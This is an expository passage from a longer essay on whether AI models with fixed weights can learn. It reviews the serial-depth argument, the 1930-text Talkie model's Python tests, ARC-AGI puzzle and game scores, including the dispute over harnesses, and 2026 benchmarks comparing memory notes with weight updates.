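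The sceptics mainly argue that letting a system's weights keep changing would not help much if it still needed thousands of examples for every lesson. The KataGo experiments support this, since years of further training did not teach it what a beginner learns in a minute. But they do not show that machines always learn this slowly. Both programs learned mostly by trial and error over huge numbers of games, whereas a language model that reads and understands an explanation of the trick can use it at once.

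The same sceptics argue that a short match hides an advantage AlphaStar's human opponents had. In a match of five games, the program can win with strategies the person has never seen. Over a hundred games in a month, the person can find the program's habits and exploit them, while the program keeps playing the same way. The evidence from StarCraft is anecdotal, since some top players guessed that this was why AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings. KataGo provides much better evidence. It had been public for years, and professionals had used it to analyse their games, before anyone is known to have exploited its blind spot. After one group published the method, others used it to beat several Go programs.

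A high average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a fixed planner will do against someone trying to defeat it. This matters for a fraud detector or a negotiator, whose opponents learn, and much less for a program that designs bridges, which has no opponent looking for mistakes in its calculations.

### New mathematics from a fixed model

In late 2025, some sceptics also claimed that language models had never produced a correct and new idea in any field. If that were still true, search over a fixed model would seem only to rearrange what people already know. Mathematics offers a fair test, because experts or a proof checker can check whether an argument is correct, and an open problem has no published solution for the model to have memorised.

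If a fixed model attempted 100 open problems within a fixed budget and solved three, a single correct proof would be enough to refute the claim that language models never produce anything both correct and new. But a 3% success rate wouldn't show that the system could settle open questions at will.

The budget would make the other 97 failures hard to interpret. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts would fail 99% of the time. The failures might therefore include both problems that more search would solve and problems that need an idea the model could not produce however long it searched. It would also be unclear how much search contributed to the three successes. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same problems with several different budgets, as in the experiments on Go.

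A system can find a solution that is new to mathematics without being changed by it. Suppose a model spends a week of computing time on a problem and discovers a lemma, a smaller result that makes the proof possible. If nothing stores the lemma, the model may need another week to find it again for a related problem. A mathematician who made the same discovery would see the whole field differently afterward and would probably try the lemma first on the next problem.

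So a discovery that is new to the world is good evidence of how much a system can work out from what it already knows, and it counts directly towards definitions of AGI based only on results. It is not evidence of lasting learning, because the people who read the proof, rather than the model, keep the discovery. They can pass it on by training the next model on it or by pasting it into this model's context. In the second case, how much the discovery helps the model depends on how well it can use something it has only just read.

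## Learning something new within one session

A language model can often immediately use a new lemma pasted into its context if the lemma is about objects the model already knows. Learning a whole unfamiliar subject is much harder because each part depends on other parts that are also unfamiliar. People who doubt that a fixed model could be generally intelligent often have this harder kind of learning in mind.

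### A textbook on an unknown subject

One sceptical argument uses a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers removed the subject, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data. After training, they fixed the weights and put several linear algebra textbooks in the context. The test is whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and then develop the subject further. The sceptic predicts that it would fail, however long its context and however much reasoning it wrote down.

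A sentence in a textbook on an unfamiliar subject usually relates one new idea to another. "The rank of a matrix is the dimension of its column space" doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what a matrix, a rank or a column space is. A student would be lost at first too, but after some weeks of study she would understand both the sentence and her own notes because her brain had changed. If she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they would help about as much as the unread textbook did. Unlike the student's brain, the model's weights don't change as it reads the textbook and its own notes.

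The sceptic distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A longer context or a better filing system helps an AI keep track of information. But no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of an expert with twenty years in the field, because the expert has learned new ways of thinking as well as more facts.

The same sceptic argues that a model cannot acquire this kind of learning by copying a learner. DeepMind's deep Q-network, from 2013, started with random weights and learned to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it played. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is trained on a million rounds of such a program's practice to predict its next move. Its developers then fix its weights and let it continue playing on its own. With unlimited computing power, an ideal predictor could work out the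 original learning procedure and run it, but a real transformer would have to reproduce, with its activations alone, what the other program achieved by changing its weights millions of times. The sceptic thinks this will not work in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning procedure would do over a million updates is to carry them out.

This leaves room for learning on a small scale. In 2022, researchers showed that a transformer reading examples can imitate a few steps of weight updating. The networks described earlier, which learned to play slot machines with fixed weights, are also evidence that activations alone can support some learning. But someone learning linear algebra has to build each idea on the last, which takes more than the few counts a slot-machine player needs to remember.

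Some researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. These results are hard to interpret, because someone who watches a friend explore a maze and then walks straight to the exit has learned that maze, but not necessarily how to explore mazes. A better test would end the training records while the original program was still improving, then check whether the transformer went on to find strategies it had never seen. An informal experiment of roughly this kind trained a small recurrent network to copy a slot-machine strategy from runs of 50 plays. The network kept learning up to the 100th play, beyond what it had seen in training, though the skill was very simple.

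### Why the number of layers matters

The linear algebra argument depends on how a transformer processes text. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. When the model processes a new token, layer 5 can use the results from layer 4 for earlier tokens, but not those from layer 50. A model that reads a million tokens can therefore do far more work in parallel than one that reads ten, but it can't do more sequential steps before it produces its next token. Researchers call this limit serial depth.

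A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Let *L* be the number of layers, and suppose that working out an unfamiliar concept takes *c* layers once the concepts it rests on are in place. A chain of *n* such concepts fits into a single pass only if

*n* × *c* ≤ *L*

Suppose the model has 100 layers and needs 20 of them to understand each new concept. It could then get through a chain of five concepts, each depending on the one before. The chain in a real textbook could soon become too long. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader has to understand how a matrix acts on a vector, and before that what matrices and vectors are. A concept that the model learned in training might take only a layer or two, which would allow a much longer chain.

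The limit applies to one pass. The model feeds each token it chooses back into the first layer, so the result of all 100 layers can influence the next pass from its first layer onward. A model that writes 1,000 tokens could in principle carry out 100,000 steps in sequence. But each token carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, whereas the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers.

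The argument applies mainly to transformers, because a recurrent network avoids the bottleneck of compressing its activations into a word. In principle, a recurrent network with a billion activations could simulate another network's billion weights and the procedure that updates them. The sceptic accepts this but doubts that anyone could train such a network or run it at a reasonable cost.

### Notes, stored activations and familiar ideas

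The main reply is that written reasoning can make a hard idea easier for later passes to process. After working through a difficult chapter on matrices, a model could write, "A matrix is a recipe for stretching and turning arrows." Later passes would not have to repeat that work, because the sentence uses familiar words that the early layers could interpret quickly. In the formula, a good explanation reduces *c*, and may also reduce *n* by letting the model skip some intermediate ideas.

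The sceptic answers that the textbooks already contain sentences like that, so the model's writing only adds to the text that the next pass must interpret from the beginning. But textbooks are written for people. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several when one fails, and for noticing when it has not understood. Both sides agree that if no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, it could not make sustained progress on the subject. They disagree about whether such a text exists and whether training would teach the model to write it.

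Another reply concerns the key-value cache, which stores activations from text the model has already read. The model uses the cache to process each new token, so changing the cache affects the output much as changing the weights would. If the model has written a good explanation of matrices, later tokens could use the activations stored at the end of that explanation as a ready-made concept. The depth limit still partly applies, because the lower layers of the cache hold only shallow results, and a new token can use the deeper results only in its own later layers.

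In *Cartridges* (2025), Hazy Research, a Stanford group, tested how much such a cache can hold by training it directly, adjusting its numbers by the method normally used for weights. With a cache 125 times smaller than usual, the model memorised a 128,000-token financial document almost perfectly and could complete any passage from it. But memorising the text was not enough for the model to use it well. It answered varied questions about the document poorly, so the group then trained the cache on artificial conversations about the text. The experiment supports the claim that activations can store as much as a modest change to the weights. It gives less support to the idea that a model could build such a cache just by reading, because a separate training procedure built this one.

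The most important reply for AGI is that much useful work may need few new concepts. Statistics, programming and machine learning already have well-developed ideas, and a model that knows them all could do useful work for a long time by combining them. The sceptic partly agrees, since some language models were trained on around 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century to read, day and night. An eight-hour programming job that teaches a human programmer a lot might contain nothing new to such a model.

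Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which consists of knowledge and practised skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A related essay argues that language models are much stronger in the first than in the second, because training is good at storing patterns. For instance, models that did well on a school examination could still do mediocre work elsewhere. If this is right, companies would have to collect or generate data for each new field, and abilities would grow unevenly. The essay's author gave only about a 20% chance that this would seriously slow progress. One reader pointed out that the stored patterns could include habits of exploring a new situation and learning from what happens, and a model with those habits would appear to have considerable fluid intelligence.

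Both sides rely on untested premises. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when the sceptic proposed it, so his prediction rests on indirect evidence. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worse in unusual private codebases full of connections they have never seen. Both facts fit his account, but they could have other explanations. Companies might buy data because training on it is cheaper than putting it into every context, and models can lose track of details in a long context even when every concept in it is familiar. The optimists have not shown that a model can write explanations that keep working as a new subject gets more advanced. Nobody has measured how much paid work depends on concepts absent from a model's training data.

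### A model from 1930 learns some Python

The closest thing to the linear algebra experiment comes from a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist then, so the model should know nothing about programming.

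The researchers tested whether such models could learn to program in Python from their context alone. They showed each model several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, gave it new programming problems, and measured its pass@100, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. They gave the same test to models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code.

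The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more computing power in training. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example in the context. The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "b" becomes "g". The context included the encoding function, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse function. That is possible, but with 100 attempts at each problem, a model that often copies an example with one symbol changed would sometimes make the right change by luck.

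The result agrees with the sceptic's prediction but tests it only weakly, because Talkie is small by current standards and the optimists would not expect it to succeed either. Its examples were also finished programs, with no textbook to explain what a variable or a loop is. Poor scans of old books held it back too. In a separate experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Still, Talkie did about as well as its modern twin on core language and number tasks, so the gap in programming probably doesn't come from poor language skills alone.

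Some later text also got into the training data, so Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This matters less for Python than for history, because a later editor's introduction to an old book is more likely to mention a war than to contain code.

A stronger test would give one copy of the model modern material in its context, train another copy on the same material, and then ask both to solve problems that build on it. Levine and colleagues reported no such comparison. They planned to train a model at about the level of GPT-3, and estimated there was enough old text to train one resembling the original ChatGPT. If a model of that size failed to learn from a good textbook, the failure would be considerably stronger evidence.

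In July 2026, researchers published a comparison of methods for updating models. They found that distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the behaviour it shows with extra information in its context, accumulated knowledge steadily but was bad at replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context saved computing power but did little to help the model learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, but could go wrong when the rewards were unreliable. The researchers concluded that some kinds of change require updating the weights, while others can be handled with notes and other tools outside the model. The comparison doesn't show whether a model could learn an entire subject from its context, but it is evidence against assuming that updating the weights always works better.

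### Changing the weights for one puzzle

Researchers have more evidence about small problems with unfamiliar rules, largely because of the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, created the first version. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

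For several years, language models did badly at these puzzles, and the best competition entries relied on test-time training. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The program can hide one pair, have the network predict it from the other two, and adjust the weights according to the error. Hiding each pair in turn gives three practice problems. Quarter turns and mirror images give eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours in ten ways makes 240. After training on these, the network attempts the real question.

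This procedure changes the weights, but the program usually restores the original ones before the next puzzle, so nothing learned is kept. Having fixed weights is therefore different from having no lasting learning. A network that retrains itself for each puzzle and then resets retains nothing even after a thousand puzzles, while a planner whose weights never change could still improve through its notes.

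In newer versions of the method, a network keeps adjusting some of its weights as it reads ordinary text. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls a leading design "essentially meta-learned fine-tuning", because earlier training prepares the network to benefit from these adjustments. The Japanese company Sakana AI takes another approach, using a separate network that reads a document and directly produces a small set of weight changes, which avoids slower training on the document.

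The grid puzzles no longer provide a good argument that such changes are necessary. The best of 1,455 teams in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Commercial models like this one normally keep their weights fixed in use, so its scores show that a large enough fixed model can solve nearly all such puzzles without test-time training. They do not show that reasoning in context beats test-time training at equal cost, because the competitors used small models on a tight budget and faced a different set of hidden puzzles.

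Some of this success may come from familiarity with the format. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to colours by name while reasoning about an ARC puzzle, although its input contained only numbers. Its training data had evidently included enough such puzzles for it to match numbers to colours. The data may not have included this particular puzzle, but the task was less new to the model than the puzzle's designers had intended.

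### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires the player to discover the rules by acting. Each environment is a simple turn-based game with several levels and no instructions, so the player starts without knowing what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploring, modeling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

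The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions it uses. The formula draws on a measure from robot navigation, in which a robot that reaches its goal by a path twice as long as necessary gets half the credit. A player that eventually completes a level by trying every possible action therefore scores poorly. Harder levels count for more than the introductory ones, which mostly teach the controls.

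To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. Each attempted around nine games in a 90-minute session, and people solved every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes those who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a typical participant's performance.

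At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. This is the rescored figure that Buntz (2026) lists alongside the September results in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Two later models scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind them, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The table shows the results that followed.

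| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official harness |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
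| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

A testing harness sends the model each new screen and carries out the action the model chooses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses used in September. The November scores may well come from the Provider Adapter, so they may not be directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

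The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months came from new models, not from one model that improved with practice. Developers changed the weights between releases and may have trained later models on similar games, since 25 of the environments are public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models had solved six of those 25 by July. The headline scores come from other games that ARC Prize keeps private, so memorising the public ones would not be enough, but training on this kind of game could help. If it did, the models learned from training how to explore an unfamiliar game, but still had to work out the rules of each new one.

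A model that does well on the grid puzzles can still do badly in the games. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has almost the same scores, 96.5% and 83.9%. But on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44%. Differences between harnesses may account for part of this gap, but working out a rule from examples on the page still seems to be a different skill from deciding what to try next and learning from the result.

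### What the model keeps between moves

Astra's two scores show how much a model's performance depends on what it can remember of its own work. On the Standard harness, it writes notes and selects which to keep as the game continues. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

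Suppose an AI player steps on a blue tile and a door opens. The player suspects that the door opened only because it was carrying a key. If it keeps only the note "blue tile opens door", it loses that suspicion, and ten moves later it may return to the tile without the key and not know why the door stays shut. A system that keeps its full reasoning doesn't have to guess in advance which details will matter.

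OpenAI had raised this problem in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same set-up for every company's models. In September it began to publish both kinds of result.

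The next table gives Astra's scores at each setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score and cut the cost of the whole test from about $38,000 to $26,000. With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference, because Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting. Keeping more of what had happened in the game therefore helped much more than thinking longer about each move. The adapter changes several things at once, so we can't tell from these scores whether the preserved reasoning or the fuller record of the conversation helped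 more. The dip at low effort is odd, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.

Astra's notes show what it learned. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for part of a plan to move coloured mechanisms in a certain order. Another note recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In a separate test that let it run its own code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. None of this changed its weights, but by the later levels it had a working model of a game it had known nothing about at the start.

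It also learned with little experience. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to still need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games, but a leading model that has worked out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. This is hard to reconcile with the view that systems with fixed weights must always learn slowly, at least where the rules are simple and stay the same.

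### Is Astra AGI?

The people who run ARC-AGI-3 expressed doubts about OpenAI's suggestion that Astra might be AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. It quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra had in effect matched people on this benchmark and had become much better at learning efficiently in unfamiliar environments.

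Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the same harness, scores improved from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was still lacking. Before any model came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize had announced that such a score would not prove a system to be AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and a person can finish one in minutes. They involve nothing like learning a profession or inventing a branch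 of mathematics.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree partly about which score to use. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. OpenAI argues that every test measures a model together with the program around it, so the test should use the set-up that customers use. OpenAI's position is better for judging what a complete system can do, because a person doesn't forget their own reasoning after every move, and it would be strange to require this of a machine. The Standard score is more informative for comparing models from different companies, or for finding out how well a model chooses what to remember.

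Neither score shows whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. A model could learn every game in the collection within minutes and still do badly at a job that takes months to learn.

Of the three readings of "cannot learn", these results matter most for the no-carry-over case. A system in the no-learning case could do little in ARC-AGI-3, because once the evidence from a move had left the screen, the system could not use it to choose a later move. Current models clearly don't fit that case. If we count each game as one session, both harnesses test what a fixed model can learn before it has to start again. By late 2026, the best models could learn the rules of a short, unfamiliar game about as efficiently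 as people. The linear algebra argument also concerns the no-carry-over case, but it is about a much deeper kind of learning, and Talkie's one-line programs are the closest anyone has come to testing it.

The note-keeping case is harder to judge from these games. The Standard harness resembles it on a small scale, because the model depends on notes to carry its discoveries from one request to the next. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that even a very capable model can leave something it will need out of its notes. But those notes have to last only until the end of a game, and the published scores don't show whether Astra would play its tenth game better for having played the first nine.

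## Learning from one task to the next, in tests and at work

A tester can check whether a system plays its tenth game better for having played nine others by running the tenth game twice, once with everything the system kept from the earlier games and once from a fresh start. Any consistent difference between the scores comes from what it kept. Several groups built tests on this idea in 2026, mostly to examine systems that keep notes.

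### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) covers six kinds of work: programming, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying databases, forecasting sales and playing poker. In each, the system works through a series of problems that share a hidden structure it could not have learned in training.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have deliberately obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Once it has worked out the conventions, it should need very few queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

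Asawa and colleagues measure learning by a system's gain:

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*max − *r*₀)

Here *r*₁ is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ is the same system's average reward when it starts every problem afresh, and *r*max is the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.40 when starting afresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A system that does very well from the start but learns nothing has a gain of zero.

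The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
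| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

(The notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and looks up the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps one conversation going and shortens the older parts.)

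Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than purpose-built memory. Their results support this for ACE and for the notepad with GPT-5.4. But Mem0 did as well as the full conversation at the same cost, and the notepad with Gemini did slightly better than the full conversation. Many of the intervals overlap, so repeating the test could change parts of the ranking.

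The system with the highest gain never ended its session, so it counts here as a system with no carry-over and a very long session. A few dozen problems fit into one context, but a year of work would not. The result therefore suggests that current note-taking works poorly, but it doesn't show that a system can do without notes.

Even that system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. It gained almost nothing in programming, poker or epidemiology, where coincidental correlations seem to have misled it. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it after feedback contradicted it.

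The researchers also measured separately what a system carried over when the environment changed and what it learned between changes. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, although it adapted less well to new information. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full conversation carried over almost nothing.

These figures may already be out of date, because one of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than models released later the same year. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

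### Whether earlier work is worth remembering

Memory can help only if earlier tasks contain something that later ones need. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of ordering tasks. A composed stream is designed so that later tasks can use solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For instance, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it to build a calendar. A naive stream combines tasks without ensuring any such connection.

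Memory designs tested on coding, research and language tasks were hard to tell apart on naive streams, whose tasks weren't arranged to build on one another. Composed streams, whose tasks were arranged that way, showed more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. On naive streams and on tasks held back from the stream, memory often gave only a small gain and sometimes made the agent worse. A test can therefore understate the value of memory if its tasks leave nothing to reuse, or overstate it if reusable material was planted in advance. An office job probably lies between the two kinds of stream, since the same clients and software keep coming back but nobody arranges the work to be instructive.

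*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests agents on five streams of 100 subtasks each, ordered by difficulty and by how far skills can carry over. After each subtask, the agent gets feedback and can add to or revise a store of skills. *ContinualSkillBench* found that agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence than when they did each one independently, but the benefit varied widely between models and subjects.

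Notes can also get worse as a system revises them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared lessons written from a whole batch of tasks at once with lessons that the system kept updating as tasks arrived. The updated lessons led to scores 17 to 38 points lower, probably because each revision starts from an earlier summary, so a detail that one version drops is missing from all later ones. Experience at work arrives gradually, but a system could keep its original records and occasionally rewrite its lessons from those.

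Other results are more encouraging. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes an agent that draws general lessons from its attempts and looks them up later. VentureBeat reports that the method raised success on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, by up to 8.3 percentage points over an agent without memory. The agent's early notes were simple reminders, such as to look for page links, but later ones included a rule to keep checking its task against the active page filters so that it didn't work from incomplete data. That rule is closer to a technique than to a stored fact, which is evidence that notes can hold more than facts.

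Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported improvements to agents come from optimising an agent once against a fixed benchmark. This doesn't test whether the agent can keep improving as new tasks arrive, as it would need to at work.

### Notes and weight changes on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026), discussed earlier, tested notes and weight changes on the same tasks. The researchers tried eight updating methods and used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for nearly all the tests.

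Two methods don't change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains the kind of playbook described above. Four methods train all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on correct answers, GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and SDFT and SDPO are kinds of distillation that tie the model's training to an earlier version of itself. The last two methods compress information. Cartridges is the trained cache described earlier, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

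Every method goes through the same stages in the same order and carries forward what it produced. After each stage, the researchers test it on all the stages, including those it has not reached. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on stage *j* after training on stage *i*, and there are *K* stages, then

backward transfer = average of *R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*) over stages 1 to *K* − 1

If a system scores 60% on finance just after studying it and 35% at the end, finance contributes −25 points to the average. A second measure, forward transfer, compares the system's score on each stage just before training on it with the original model's score on that stage.

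The first experiment had three stages, on using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions, with 500 training examples each. GEPA, which rewrites a prompt, quickly improved its finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

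The comparison puts notes at a slight disadvantage because GEPA had only one set of instructions, which the biology stage rewrote. An agent with a separate file for each subject could have reopened the finance file, which is not possible with overwritten weights. Some of the lost finance score may also reflect formatting rather than lost knowledge, since each subject required its own answer format and answers in the wrong format scored zero.

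The next experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers trained on 500 changed facts per stage and separately tested facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did better than the other methods that train weights, averaging 1.6 points above the original model and gaining 6.2 points at one stage.

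Many of the "changes" were reformatted lists and similar edits, with no new fact to learn. In an appendix, Harrington and colleagues removed these, rewrote the questions and gave credit for partly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts then largely disappeared. SFT and SDFT still learned almost none of the changes, but GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. So there is good evidence that SDFT handles outdated facts badly, but in the cleaner test SDPO is a counterexample to the claim that all distillation does.

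In a third experiment, the methods learned to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained on reports from 2015, then 2016, and so on to 2020. Accuracy on future years rose to about 62% with SDFT and fell with GEPA and ACE. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one future year was left to predict. Coin tosses would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so the result is too weak to show that SDFT found a lasting pattern in the market.

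Notes worked better when the task was to operate an email program. Each instruction depended on the result of the previous one, as in creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed all of these chains without training. After training on a stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. That training used another agent's experience, whereas a system learning on the job would need to use its own.

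Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts and notes alone are not enough in most of the situations they tested. They acknowledge that a larger model, or one that reasons before answering, might behave differently. This caveat matters particularly for notes, because a weak model writes and uses them badly. The experiments are therefore not strong evidence about what a leading model could do with a well-organised archive.

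### Which updates leave the model fixed

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of professional work, gives a compact description that covers both notes and training:

(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

The system's weights are *θ*, everything it keeps outside them is *s*, and its experience is *e*. The update procedure *U* turns the old weights and stored state into new ones. If the new weights *θ*′ always equal *θ*, the system is still a fixed-model planner, however much *s* changes.

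| What changes in use | Example | Still a fixed-model planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and files | An agent writes down that a client wants invoices in euros | Yes |
| A collection for retrieval | Someone adds a new regulation to the documents it can search | Yes |
| The scaffold | The agent adds a program that checks totals before it submits an invoice | Yes, though it may now search differently |
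| A generated adapter | Another network turns a manual into small weight changes | Not while the adapter is attached |
| The weights themselves | The model trains on the results of recent work | No |

The entry on adapters needs some explanation. An adapter is a small set of numbers that modifies a network without replacing it. The usual kind, LoRA, takes a table of weights *W* and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*:

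*W*′ = *W* + *αBA*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. For a table with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, *W* contains 4 million numbers, while *B* and *A* might contain 32,000 between them. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly.

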